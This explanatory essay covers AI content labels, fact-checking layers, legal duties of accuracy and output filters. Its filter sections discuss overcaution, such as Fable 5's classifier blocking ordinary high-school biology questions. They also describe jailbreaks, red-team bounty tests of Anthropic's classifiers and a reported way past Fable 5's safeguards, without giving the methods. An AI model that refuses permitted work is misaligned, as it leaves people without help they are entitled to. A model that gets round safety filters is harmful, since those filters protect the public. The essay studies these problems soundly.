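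An "AI-generated" label is also a poor guide to which advertisements deserve suspicion. A campaign may use AI to draw a sunset behind its own candidate or to invent a confession by an opponent, and both advertisements would carry the same label. A law could instead require a campaign that fabricates someone's speech to state that the person never said it. The campaign already knows the speech is fabricated, so no official would have to rule on a political argument. Wittenberg and colleagues found that adding "could mislead people" to a label lowered belief further on average, which gives the idea some support. But the law would still depend on campaigns to label their own fakes.

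### When a label need not change beliefs

Since 9 June 2026, New York law has required advertisers in the state to "conspicuously disclose" their use of synthetic performers, defined as "digitally-created media that appear as a real person". ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) reports a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, those that use AI only for translation, and those for films, games and other works that themselves feature synthetic performers.

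Governor Hochul said the disclosure "protects consumers, respects our creative workforce" and keeps the state a leader in responsible innovation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter. The main association of advertising agencies objected that the law would create uncertainty about compliance and hold back creative work. Neither side's argument depends on whether the label changes what viewers think of the product.

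One defence of such labels is that people have a right to know, and process labels do well by that standard. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, only 31 per cent of participants thought that AI had written the message, while nearly everyone given a label believed the label. Participants in the Wittenberg experiments rated "AI-generated" as much more helpful than "misleading" for understanding how a picture was made.

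Labels can also let people choose whether to spend time on AI-made material. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the Gallegos experiment, mentions a possible benefit of more informed decisions about what to read or watch. On this view, the British readers who lost interest after learning that ChatGPT had written the article were making a choice that the label made possible. But a label only lets the viewer consent, and can't supply the consent of a person whose face someone has used in a deepfake.

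The third defence is fair competition. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tend to credit the artworks they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them. Unlabelled AI work can therefore earn admiration meant for human skill. Other research has found that people lower their ratings of a work if they learn after a first impression that AI made it. If audiences react to advertisements in the same way, labels would give companies a reason to hire actors. But *Beauty Is Human* has no data on purchases, and nobody yet knows whether New York's law is creating work for actors. The fines are also small for a national advertiser.

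Labels still have drawbacks despite these defences. If viewers read "AI-generated" as "false", a publisher who honestly discloses AI use loses credibility for accurate work and has a reason to stop disclosing. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted labelled headlines even when the stories were true, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole thing. A label could avoid some of this distrust by specifying what AI did, but *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how to connect a disclosure to the part of a picture that AI altered. New York's wording improves on a bare "AI-generated" because it identifies the performer as the artificial part and implies nothing about whether the advertisement's claims are true.

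## Fact-checking layers and legal duties of accuracy

Readers can't tell from an "AI-generated" label whether an article is true, so some lawmakers and researchers want measures that address accuracy directly. A fact-checking layer automatically checks every answer. A legal duty of accuracy makes a company legally responsible for false output but lets it choose how to prevent it. Mandatory human review requires a person to check the output before anyone relies on it.

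Automatic checkers come mostly from researchers and AI companies. In *HalluHard*, a test of how often models hallucinate, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) recommend stronger verification by web search. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Meta how its chatbot checked facts, but the bill that followed required only a notice. No major AI law requires a provider to run an automatic checker on every answer. That includes the EU's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI, and the chatbot laws in New York and California.

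Legislators and regulators have more often pursued duties of accuracy. Courts and other institutions that receive documents have demanded human review. In 2023, after the Avianca case became public, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-drafted text in their filings against traditional legal sources.

### How an automatic checker works

Fan and colleagues built a checker to score other models' answers, and a checker inside a chatbot would work in much the same way:

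1. A language model splits the answer into claims small enough to check one at a time, and notes the source cited for each.
2. For each claim, a model writes a search query, looks at the results and decides whether it needs to search again, up to five times. The software opens the most promising web pages and PDFs in full.
3. The software selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
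4. A model judges whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

A chatbot would need one more step to correct the claims that fail the check, remove them, flag them for the user or withhold the whole answer.

Each step can introduce mistakes. Splitting an answer removes context, so a command in a computer program can look invented if the checker reads it without the earlier code that defines it. Fan and colleagues therefore had their checker read each program whole. SAFE, an earlier checker, reads only the snippets that a search engine displays, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is further down the page.

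The last step, judging whether a source supports a claim, is often the hardest. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited a real paper and said it collects questions on "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have passed the claim.

To test their checker, the researchers had two postgraduate students judge more than 120 claims from ten answers. The checker agreed with the students in 87.9 per cent of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, and SAFE agreed in 81.8 per cent. The students agreed with each other in 92.5 per cent, so even careful people will dispute some of a perfect checker's verdicts.

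### Errors in a checked answer

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being false. That rate is realistic, since OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts the share of incorrect claims at 4.5 per cent for GPT-5-thinking, a leading model of 2025, even when it could search the web. Suppose also that a checker catches 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones.

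On average, the answer contains 19 true claims and one false one. The checker flags an average of 0.95 true claims and 0.8 false ones, so only 46 per cent of its flags (0.8 / 1.75) are right. Each claim has a 1 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.2) of being false and getting past the checker. The chance that at least one of the 20 claims is false and gets past is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

The checker reduces the share of answers containing an unflagged error from 64 per cent to nearly one in five. This is a large improvement but still a poor basis for a guarantee. False alarms also make it hard to decide what to do with a flag. A chatbot that withheld every answer with at least one flag would withhold 84 per cent of its answers. Deleting only the flagged claims would keep the answers but remove about one true claim from each.

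Flags become less trustworthy as models improve, because fewer of the claims being checked are false. If 1 per cent of claims were false, undetected errors would remain in 4 per cent of answers, but only 14 per cent of flags would be right. Users who kept finding nothing wrong with flagged claims might reasonably start to ignore the flags.

Real errors are not independent, because one false assumption can produce several false claims. For a given error rate, this means that more answers contain no errors and the rest contain more. A checker may also rely on the same mistaken web page as the model it checks, in which case it will miss far more errors than its average catch rate suggests.

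### How far search and checking reduce hallucination

Many AI systems already search for documents before answering, a method called retrieval. Legal research companies were early to sell it as a cure for hallucination, and some promised that their tools would not make up citations. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested those promises in 2024 with about 200 legal questions. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. That was better than GPT-4, a general model of the time, but far short of what the companies had advertised. The products have changed since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

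HalluHard reuses some of the Stanford questions and adds others on research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has an opening question and two follow-ups, and the model must cite sources for its factual claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, where citations are rare, the researchers counted answers that used software or functions that don't exist. They ran two leading models of late 2025 with and without web search, and found these hallucination rates:

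| | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The questions are hard by design, and a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure, so these are not ordinary error rates. Comparing the columns is more informative. Search halved the average rate for one model and cut it by less than a third for the other, but in two of the eight comparisons the rate rose slightly.

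Search works best against invented sources, the failure in the Avianca case. On research questions, Opus 4.5 gave a bad reference for 38.6 per cent of claims without search and 7.0 per cent with it. Even with search, 29.5 per cent of its claims and 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2-thinking's went beyond what the source supported. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. A misdescribed source is harder for a reader to catch than an invented one, because looking it up confirms that it exists.

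Few errors remain on easier questions. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate* figures, GPT-5-thinking's error rate on FActScore, a test that asks models for short biographies, was 3.7 per cent with browsing disabled and 1.0 per cent with browsing enabled.

Better models have helped about as much as search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released that August made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones. OpenAI graded the answers with another model that could search the web, so the figures leave out any errors that this automatic checker missed.

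### Why models guess

A model could avoid many false statements without a checker by answering "I don't know" when it is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests for models discourage this.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from its regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and if the training text mentions it only once, the model has little to learn it from. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true.

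Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model scores best by always guessing.

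They propose stating a penalty in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so answering pays only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

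*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a test of a simple checker that needs no outside sources, using four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice, compares the two answers and declines to respond if they conflict. For GPT-5, the reported scores imply that this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions, while correct answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent. Most users would probably prefer the checked version, but it looks worse on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. All four models showed the same pattern. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score.

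This explains well why a company might leave out a checker that works, but it is less convincing as an argument that companies are forced to. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and a developer can score its own models however it likes before releasing them. The paper's own evidence includes a counterexample. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declines many questions and makes far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini scores slightly lower on accuracy.

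Whether hallucination is inevitable depends partly on the definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says it isn't, because a model can abstain when uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one, so abstaining seems to count as a failure too. The two results are compatible because a model that can't answer everything correctly can still avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining.

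### How AI fact-checks affect readers

A checker that displays a verdict, instead of silently correcting the answer, helps only if readers believe the verdict. In two recent experiments, readers mostly believed it.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, question a fact-checking chatbot about each one, and rate it again. Two experiments used left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the chatbot. When the chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85 points. The chatbot's politics made little difference, even to participants with opposing views.

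The chatbot also swayed people when it was wrong. When it called a true headline false, trust in it fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, slightly more than for headlines that really were false. That may be because trust in the true headlines was higher to begin with, so it had further to fall. When the chatbot called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 and 0.27 points.

The chatbots were right about 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the version and the type of headline, so they did more good than harm overall. But the conditions were favourable, because the false headlines came from fact-checking websites and the researchers told the chatbots to consult such sites where possible. A rumour that no human has yet checked would be harder to judge. People who rate the same headline twice may also feel expected to change their minds.

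A weaker checker can catch nearly every falsehood and still not reliably help readers. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that the model identified 90 per cent of false headlines, but was unsure about 65 per cent of true ones and called another 20 per cent false. According to He and colleagues, these fact-checks did not reliably help people tell true headlines from false ones.

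Chatbot replies tailored to each person may make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received such replies moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.1 in a control group. Tailored replies could presumably also move people towards false beliefs.

### Duties of accuracy in law

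A legal duty of accuracy works rather like Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers. A company that pays for harmful mistakes but not for refusals has a reason to make its chatbot decline uncertain questions, and higher payments give it a reason to make the chatbot decline more of them. The effect depends on whose harm counts and what the law treats as true.

Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who sponsored New York's accuracy-notice bill, also introduced a liability bill, A 222. It applies to businesses and public bodies that use a chatbot in place of a human representative, but not to developers that only license the technology. Under the amended text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to liability* (2025), these businesses and public bodies "may not disclaim liability" when materially misleading or incorrect information causes a user financial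 loss or other demonstrable harm. Telling users that the chatbot isn't human is no defence. A business avoids liability if it corrects the information and substantially repairs the harm within 30 days of hearing about it, unless the harm is bodily. The bill doesn't prescribe a method for checking the chatbot's answers.

A 222 also makes businesses responsible for keeping their chatbots' answers consistent with their own policies, product details and terms of service. A 2024 case in British Columbia, Canada, shows how useful that could be. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal did not have to settle a hard question of fact, because the airline's actual policy was on its website.

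The bill would do less for people a chatbot defames. Its rule on financial and similar losses covers harm to users, so a politician falsely accused in someone else's conversation would probably have no claim. Chatbots made such false accusations against both Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced the matching Senate bill, S 5668.

Neither bill has become law. The original A 222 exempted organisations with 20 or fewer employees, according to New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), but the amended version dropped the exemption. S 5668 came close to a Senate vote in March 2025, but BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) shows that it returned to committee in January 2026. Parts of S 5668 became law through the state budget. New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025) lists a procedure for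 detecting suicidal users and the reminders that a companion chatbot isn't human, but not the duty of accuracy.

In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no provider could guarantee. The final rules, issued that July, instead require providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. They still prohibit false and harmful information that other laws ban, so the government can still act against the falsehoods it cares about most.

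European law already contains a duty of accuracy, though only for personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep such data accurate and to correct or erase mistakes. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. Kalai and colleagues also use birthdays as their standard example of a fact that models guess.

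Noyb filed a more serious complaint in 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the convicted murderer of two of his sons, in an invented story that included his real home town. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model and that a disclaimer about errors didn't satisfy the law. Unlike A 222, the GDPR protects the person described, whoever is using the chatbot. It doesn't protect someone who receives false medical advice that mentions no identifiable person.

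In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A truth-seeking model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty fits well with the evidence on guessing. But the order sets no maximum error rate, and it gives members of the public no right to sue a company whose model misleads them. Its title, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", also suggests that its drafters worried about some errors more than others.

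### Who decides what is true?

Any checker or duty of accuracy needs something to compare answers with. When a claim is disputed, somebody has to choose the sources, and that choice can decide the verdict. In a study by He and colleagues, two chatbots ran on the same model but were given different news outlets and political instructions. The right-leaning chatbot correctly identified 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines, and the left-leaning one 88 to 91 per cent. The researchers worry about the influence this gives the few companies able to build such systems. A government that required a checker would have to approve the sources or leave the choice to those companies, and its critics would have good reason to distrust either arrangement.

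Abstaining doesn't fully solve this problem. A checker could mark disputed claims as unverifiable, but someone still has to decide which claims are disputed. The label can also affect readers unpredictably. When He and colleagues' chatbots called a true headline unverifiable, trust in it fell by 0.63 points in one experiment and rose by 0.19 in the other.

Supporters of accuracy rules can point out that many useful questions have an agreed source. An airline's refund policy is whatever the airline has published, and a court's records show whether it decided a case. Software is an even clearer example. Programmers download ready-made components, called packages, from public registries, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that each invented between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the package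 names it gave. The best did no better than the best model of 2024. A program could check every name against the registry before the user saw it, and few people would call that censorship.

This reply largely answers the political objection, but an agreed source doesn't make checking reliable. A registry shows that a package exists, not that it is safe or does what the model claims, and an attacker can register harmful software under a name that models often invent. Law has authoritative sources too, yet web search did not reduce GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinations about legal cases. A simple lookup can confirm that a judgment exists, but it takes legal skill to decide whether the judgment supports an argument.

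Human review can supply that skill, but slowly. The two students who tested Fan and colleagues' checker needed around ten hours for ten answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first. A chatbot with millions of users could not have every reply checked this way. Human review is a reasonable requirement for a court filing, where one document may decide a case and a lawyer is already paid to read it. Steven Schwartz's firm could have searched a legal database and discovered within minutes that six decisions it cited were invented, so a rule like Judge Starr's requires little more than a careful lawyer would do anyway.

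## Filters on what AI systems produce

Nobody can read millions of chatbot replies before users see them, so AI companies rely on output filters to block or alter the harmful ones automatically. These filters serve a different purpose from fact-checking layers because accurate output can also be harmful, as with correct instructions for making a nerve agent, which are more dangerous than wrong ones.

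A filter is separate from the model it monitors. Companies also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. OpenAI switched its filters off when SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model still refused one dangerous task outright, while a version without refusal training carried it out. Companies add filters because some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

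Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can leave out the output filter. But Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that anyone can modify such a model after downloading it.

### Matching, keywords and classifiers

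The simplest filters compare a file with a list of known files. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, reduces each image to a fingerprint based on its pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy produces nearly the same fingerprint as the original. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children keep fingerprints of images that human reviewers have confirmed show child abuse. The software only has to find a match, not interpret the image. It can't recognise new images, which are what an image generator produces each time it runs.

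Keyword rules block text that contains listed words. They are cheap, and anyone can see why a rule blocked something, but listed words can also appear in harmless text. A rule against "breast" also blocks advice on breast cancer. A report published by the US National Coalition Against Censorship analysed almost 100 tests and studies of internet filters and collected hundreds of examples of such mistakes.

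Most filters on chatbots are now trained classifiers, which learn from examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted topics in ordinary language. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, and restricts explaining how to purify certain dangerous chemicals. A language model then wrote many permitted and restricted questions and answers, and the researchers trained another model to tell the permitted ones from the restricted ones.

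After each token the chatbot writes, one classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer there. Another classifier checks the user's request.

### Harm that depends on context

Filters work best when the output alone contains all the information they need. A known abuse image is illegal whatever its sender says about it, so the filter only has to find a match. A new image can be harder to judge. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software, which could not have told from the pictures why he took them, flagged them as abuse. The police cleared him, but Google kept his account closed.

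In chemistry and biology, the same accurate answer could often help either a drug developer or a poisoner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

A sentence about suicide can come from a novelist, a nurse or someone in danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation may. OpenAI therefore also uses a system that combines warning signs across conversations. This gives the software more context but reduces privacy somewhat. Blocking can be the wrong response even when the detection is correct, because a person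 in danger needs an answer.

Sometimes the right response depends on who is asking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 249 prompts that a model should refuse for everyone and 144 harmless ones that it should always answer. It should refuse another 149 when they come from the general public but answer them for verified researchers. A filter that checks only the text can't handle those 149 correctly for both groups.

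### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations, 100 of them harmful. Its filter detects 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 95 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.005 × 999,900). Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged conversations are harmful, although the filter classifies 99.5 per cent of all conversations correctly.

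The filter wrongly blocks about 53 conversations for each harmful one it stops, but it is still worth using if stopping a harmful one prevents more than 53 times the harm that a wrong block causes. Blocking help with a biological weapon easily passes this test if a wrong block delays someone by a few minutes, but blocking rude jokes doesn't.

How the company acts on a flag matters as much as the error rate. If it closed accounts or called the police based on a flag alone, about 98 in every 100 people affected would be innocent. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a more careful process, in which a flag blocks the response and starts an automated review, followed by human review when needed.

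### Why spam filters and image matching work

Spam filtering is perhaps the most successful use of filters, in large part because roughly half of all email is spam. If the filter from the example above checked a million emails, half of them spam, it would correctly flag 475,000 and wrongly flag 2,500, so 99.5 per cent of its flags would be right.

Email companies have other advantages too. Users keep supplying examples by marking messages as spam, and the filter can use evidence about the sender as well as the words. Mistakes do little harm, since a missed advertisement takes a second to delete and a wrongly flagged message is still in the spam folder. Spam filtering is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, because it made email usable without persuading spammers to stop.

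Image matching works at a far lower base rate because false matches are very rare. People have already made the difficult judgement about each image, and the software applies it to every later copy. The same pictures also circulate for years, so a list of old images keeps catching new uploads. US law also helps by requiring companies to report the abuse images they find.

Matching can even deal with consent, which software cannot detect from a picture, because the person pictured can supply that information. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults create a fingerprint of an intimate image of themselves on their own device and share only the fingerprint with participating platforms. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images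 and deepfakes.

### Results from the laboratories

The best-documented AI filters are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it for rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though some extracted harmful information. The prototype also refused a large number of harmless requests.

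An improved version was more practical. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7 per cent. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the system was viable. A year later, another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), said that these increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system.

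The newer system checks conversations in two stages. A probe that needs little computing reads signals inside the model as it works. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that sees both the question and the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests in a month of real use and would add about 1 per cent to computing costs. In 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field. Participants in an earlier contest had found a universal jailbreak for the first version. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to its Gemini models too.

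Two stages help because the strong classifier works on a smaller group of conversations, a larger share of which is harmful. If, to use invented figures, the probe catches 98 of the 100 harmful conversations in the earlier million and flags 5 per cent of the rest, it passes about 50,000 to the strong classifier. If that classifier then catches 97 per cent of the harmful ones it receives and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others, the system stops 95 harmful conversations, as before. It blocks only about 500 harmless ones instead of 5,000, though these still make up most of the blocks.

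These are the laboratories' own results, and the detection figures come from tests because a company can't count the harmful requests its filter missed in real use. SecureBio's independent test found worse results for at least one product, GPT-5.6 Sol. After its limited release, the model answered 99 per cent of the safe biology prompts but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

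Unlike most notices and labels, a filter easily meets the third condition, because blocking an output changes what the system does. Whether it also reduces harm depends on what else is available, since someone who can get the same help from an unfiltered model loses only a little time.

### Over-blocking

A low average rate of wrong blocks can hide a very high rate for particular users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. An unofficial test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 ordinary exam questions to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. A biology teacher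 would have found the model useless, while a philosopher would not have noticed the filter. The test was small, however, and describes the filter at only one moment.

Anthropic justified the very broad filter by saying it let everyone else use the model weeks or months earlier. In August the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. That figure covers only diverted requests, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic also said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

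Computer security has the same difficulty, because defenders look for the same weaknesses as attackers. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictive models hamper teams responding to attacks while their adversaries face no such limits. Anthropic responds by checking who is asking. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that security professionals can apply for access with less blocking, while the filter may interrupt other users' work, such as analysing malicious software. Verification supplies context that the text of a request lacks, but it favours people with recognised employers over students and hobbyists.

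Companies also have more reason to fear a missed case than a wrong block, because only a missed case is likely to lead to export controls. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more innocent coding requests.

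Users could see those blocks, but Anthropic at first hid its safeguards on requests about developing advanced AI models. It reasoned that hidden filters are harder to probe and so can target requests more narrowly. Willison quotes its later admission that this was "the wrong tradeoff". People who don't know that a filter has acted can't complain about it, so a company may never learn of the filter's mistakes.

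### What no filter can do

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Sarah Ball, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish every harmful prompt from harmless ones. It also identifies a setting in which filtering the output is computationally intractable. Roughly, a filter has to use less computation than the model it guards, so the model may be able to process things that the filter can't.

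The proof shows that such models exist, not how often a real filter will fail. It also concerns only filters outside the model, and the paper concludes that these filters alone can't ensure safety. Anthropic's probes read the model's internal signals, so the result doesn't rule them out. But Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Even unlimited computing power would not give a filter the context it needs. If two people with different aims should get different answers to the same question, a filter that receives only the question must produce the wrong result for one of them.

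### Filters in law before chatbots

The US Congress required internet filters long before chatbots became a policy concern. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, schools and libraries that take certain federal money for internet access must install software that blocks obscene images and child pornography. Wachs recounts in *Permissive Pornography* that a district court found that the law violated library users' free-speech rights, and that the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2003. The lead opinion relied partly on adults being able to ask a librarian to switch the filter off.

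That safeguard was important because the filters were poor. The digital rights group EFF (2003) tested them in schools and found that for every page they blocked as advertised, they wrongly blocked at least one other. eSchool News' *New report examines filtering issues and offers 4 recommendations* (2014) quoted a library report's complaint that filters still blocked educational material "while often failing to block the images proscribed by the law". Both groups opposed mandatory filtering, so their findings deserve some caution, but the law required schools and libraries to have a filter whether or not it was accurate.

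Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to keep out works that rights holders have identified. It doesn't mention filters, but a site the size of YouTube effectively needs matching software to comply. The directive also protects quotation, criticism and parody, which depend on context. Software can recognise a song in a video but can't reliably tell whether the video is parodying it.

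Poland challenged Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive as a threat to free expression. The EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022, but said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate that freedom. The directive also gives users a right to complain and have a human review the decision, which shows that European lawmakers accepted that matching would make mistakes.

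Filtering is harder when chatbot conversations concern suicide. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring at-risk users to a crisis service. Read literally, the first requirement could discourage operators from letting a chatbot discuss a bereavement. New York's law requires companies to detect signs that a user is suicidal and refer that person to help. This addresses the danger more directly, because the danger lies more in the user's situation than in any particular words. It still depends on accurate detection, but mistakenly offering a helpline number does less harm than mistakenly ending a conversation.

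### Grok's sexualised images

In early 2026 people used X's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The company first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make the same pictures, and critics called the limit "insulting" and "not effective".

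On 14 January X said it had introduced a filter that stopped all users, including subscribers, from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. The Express Tribune's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026) reports that by then California's attorney general had opened an investigation and some countries had blocked the chatbot.

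This rule works without establishing consent, which isn't visible in a finished picture. The software has the original photograph and the request, and it blocks the whole category of edits. A swimwear shop may be unable to retouch its own model's photograph, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of protecting everyone else. X announced the rule nine days after Ofcom first contacted it about the images, so a lack of technology is unlikely to explain why the company had launched the feature without such a rule.

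The restrictions covered less than the announcement suggested. Two days later, *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) noted reports that the undressing feature still worked in other applications. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made images still on the Grok platform. A filter on new requests does not remove existing images. Platforms need to remove those separately, and can then use matching to stop people from uploading them again.

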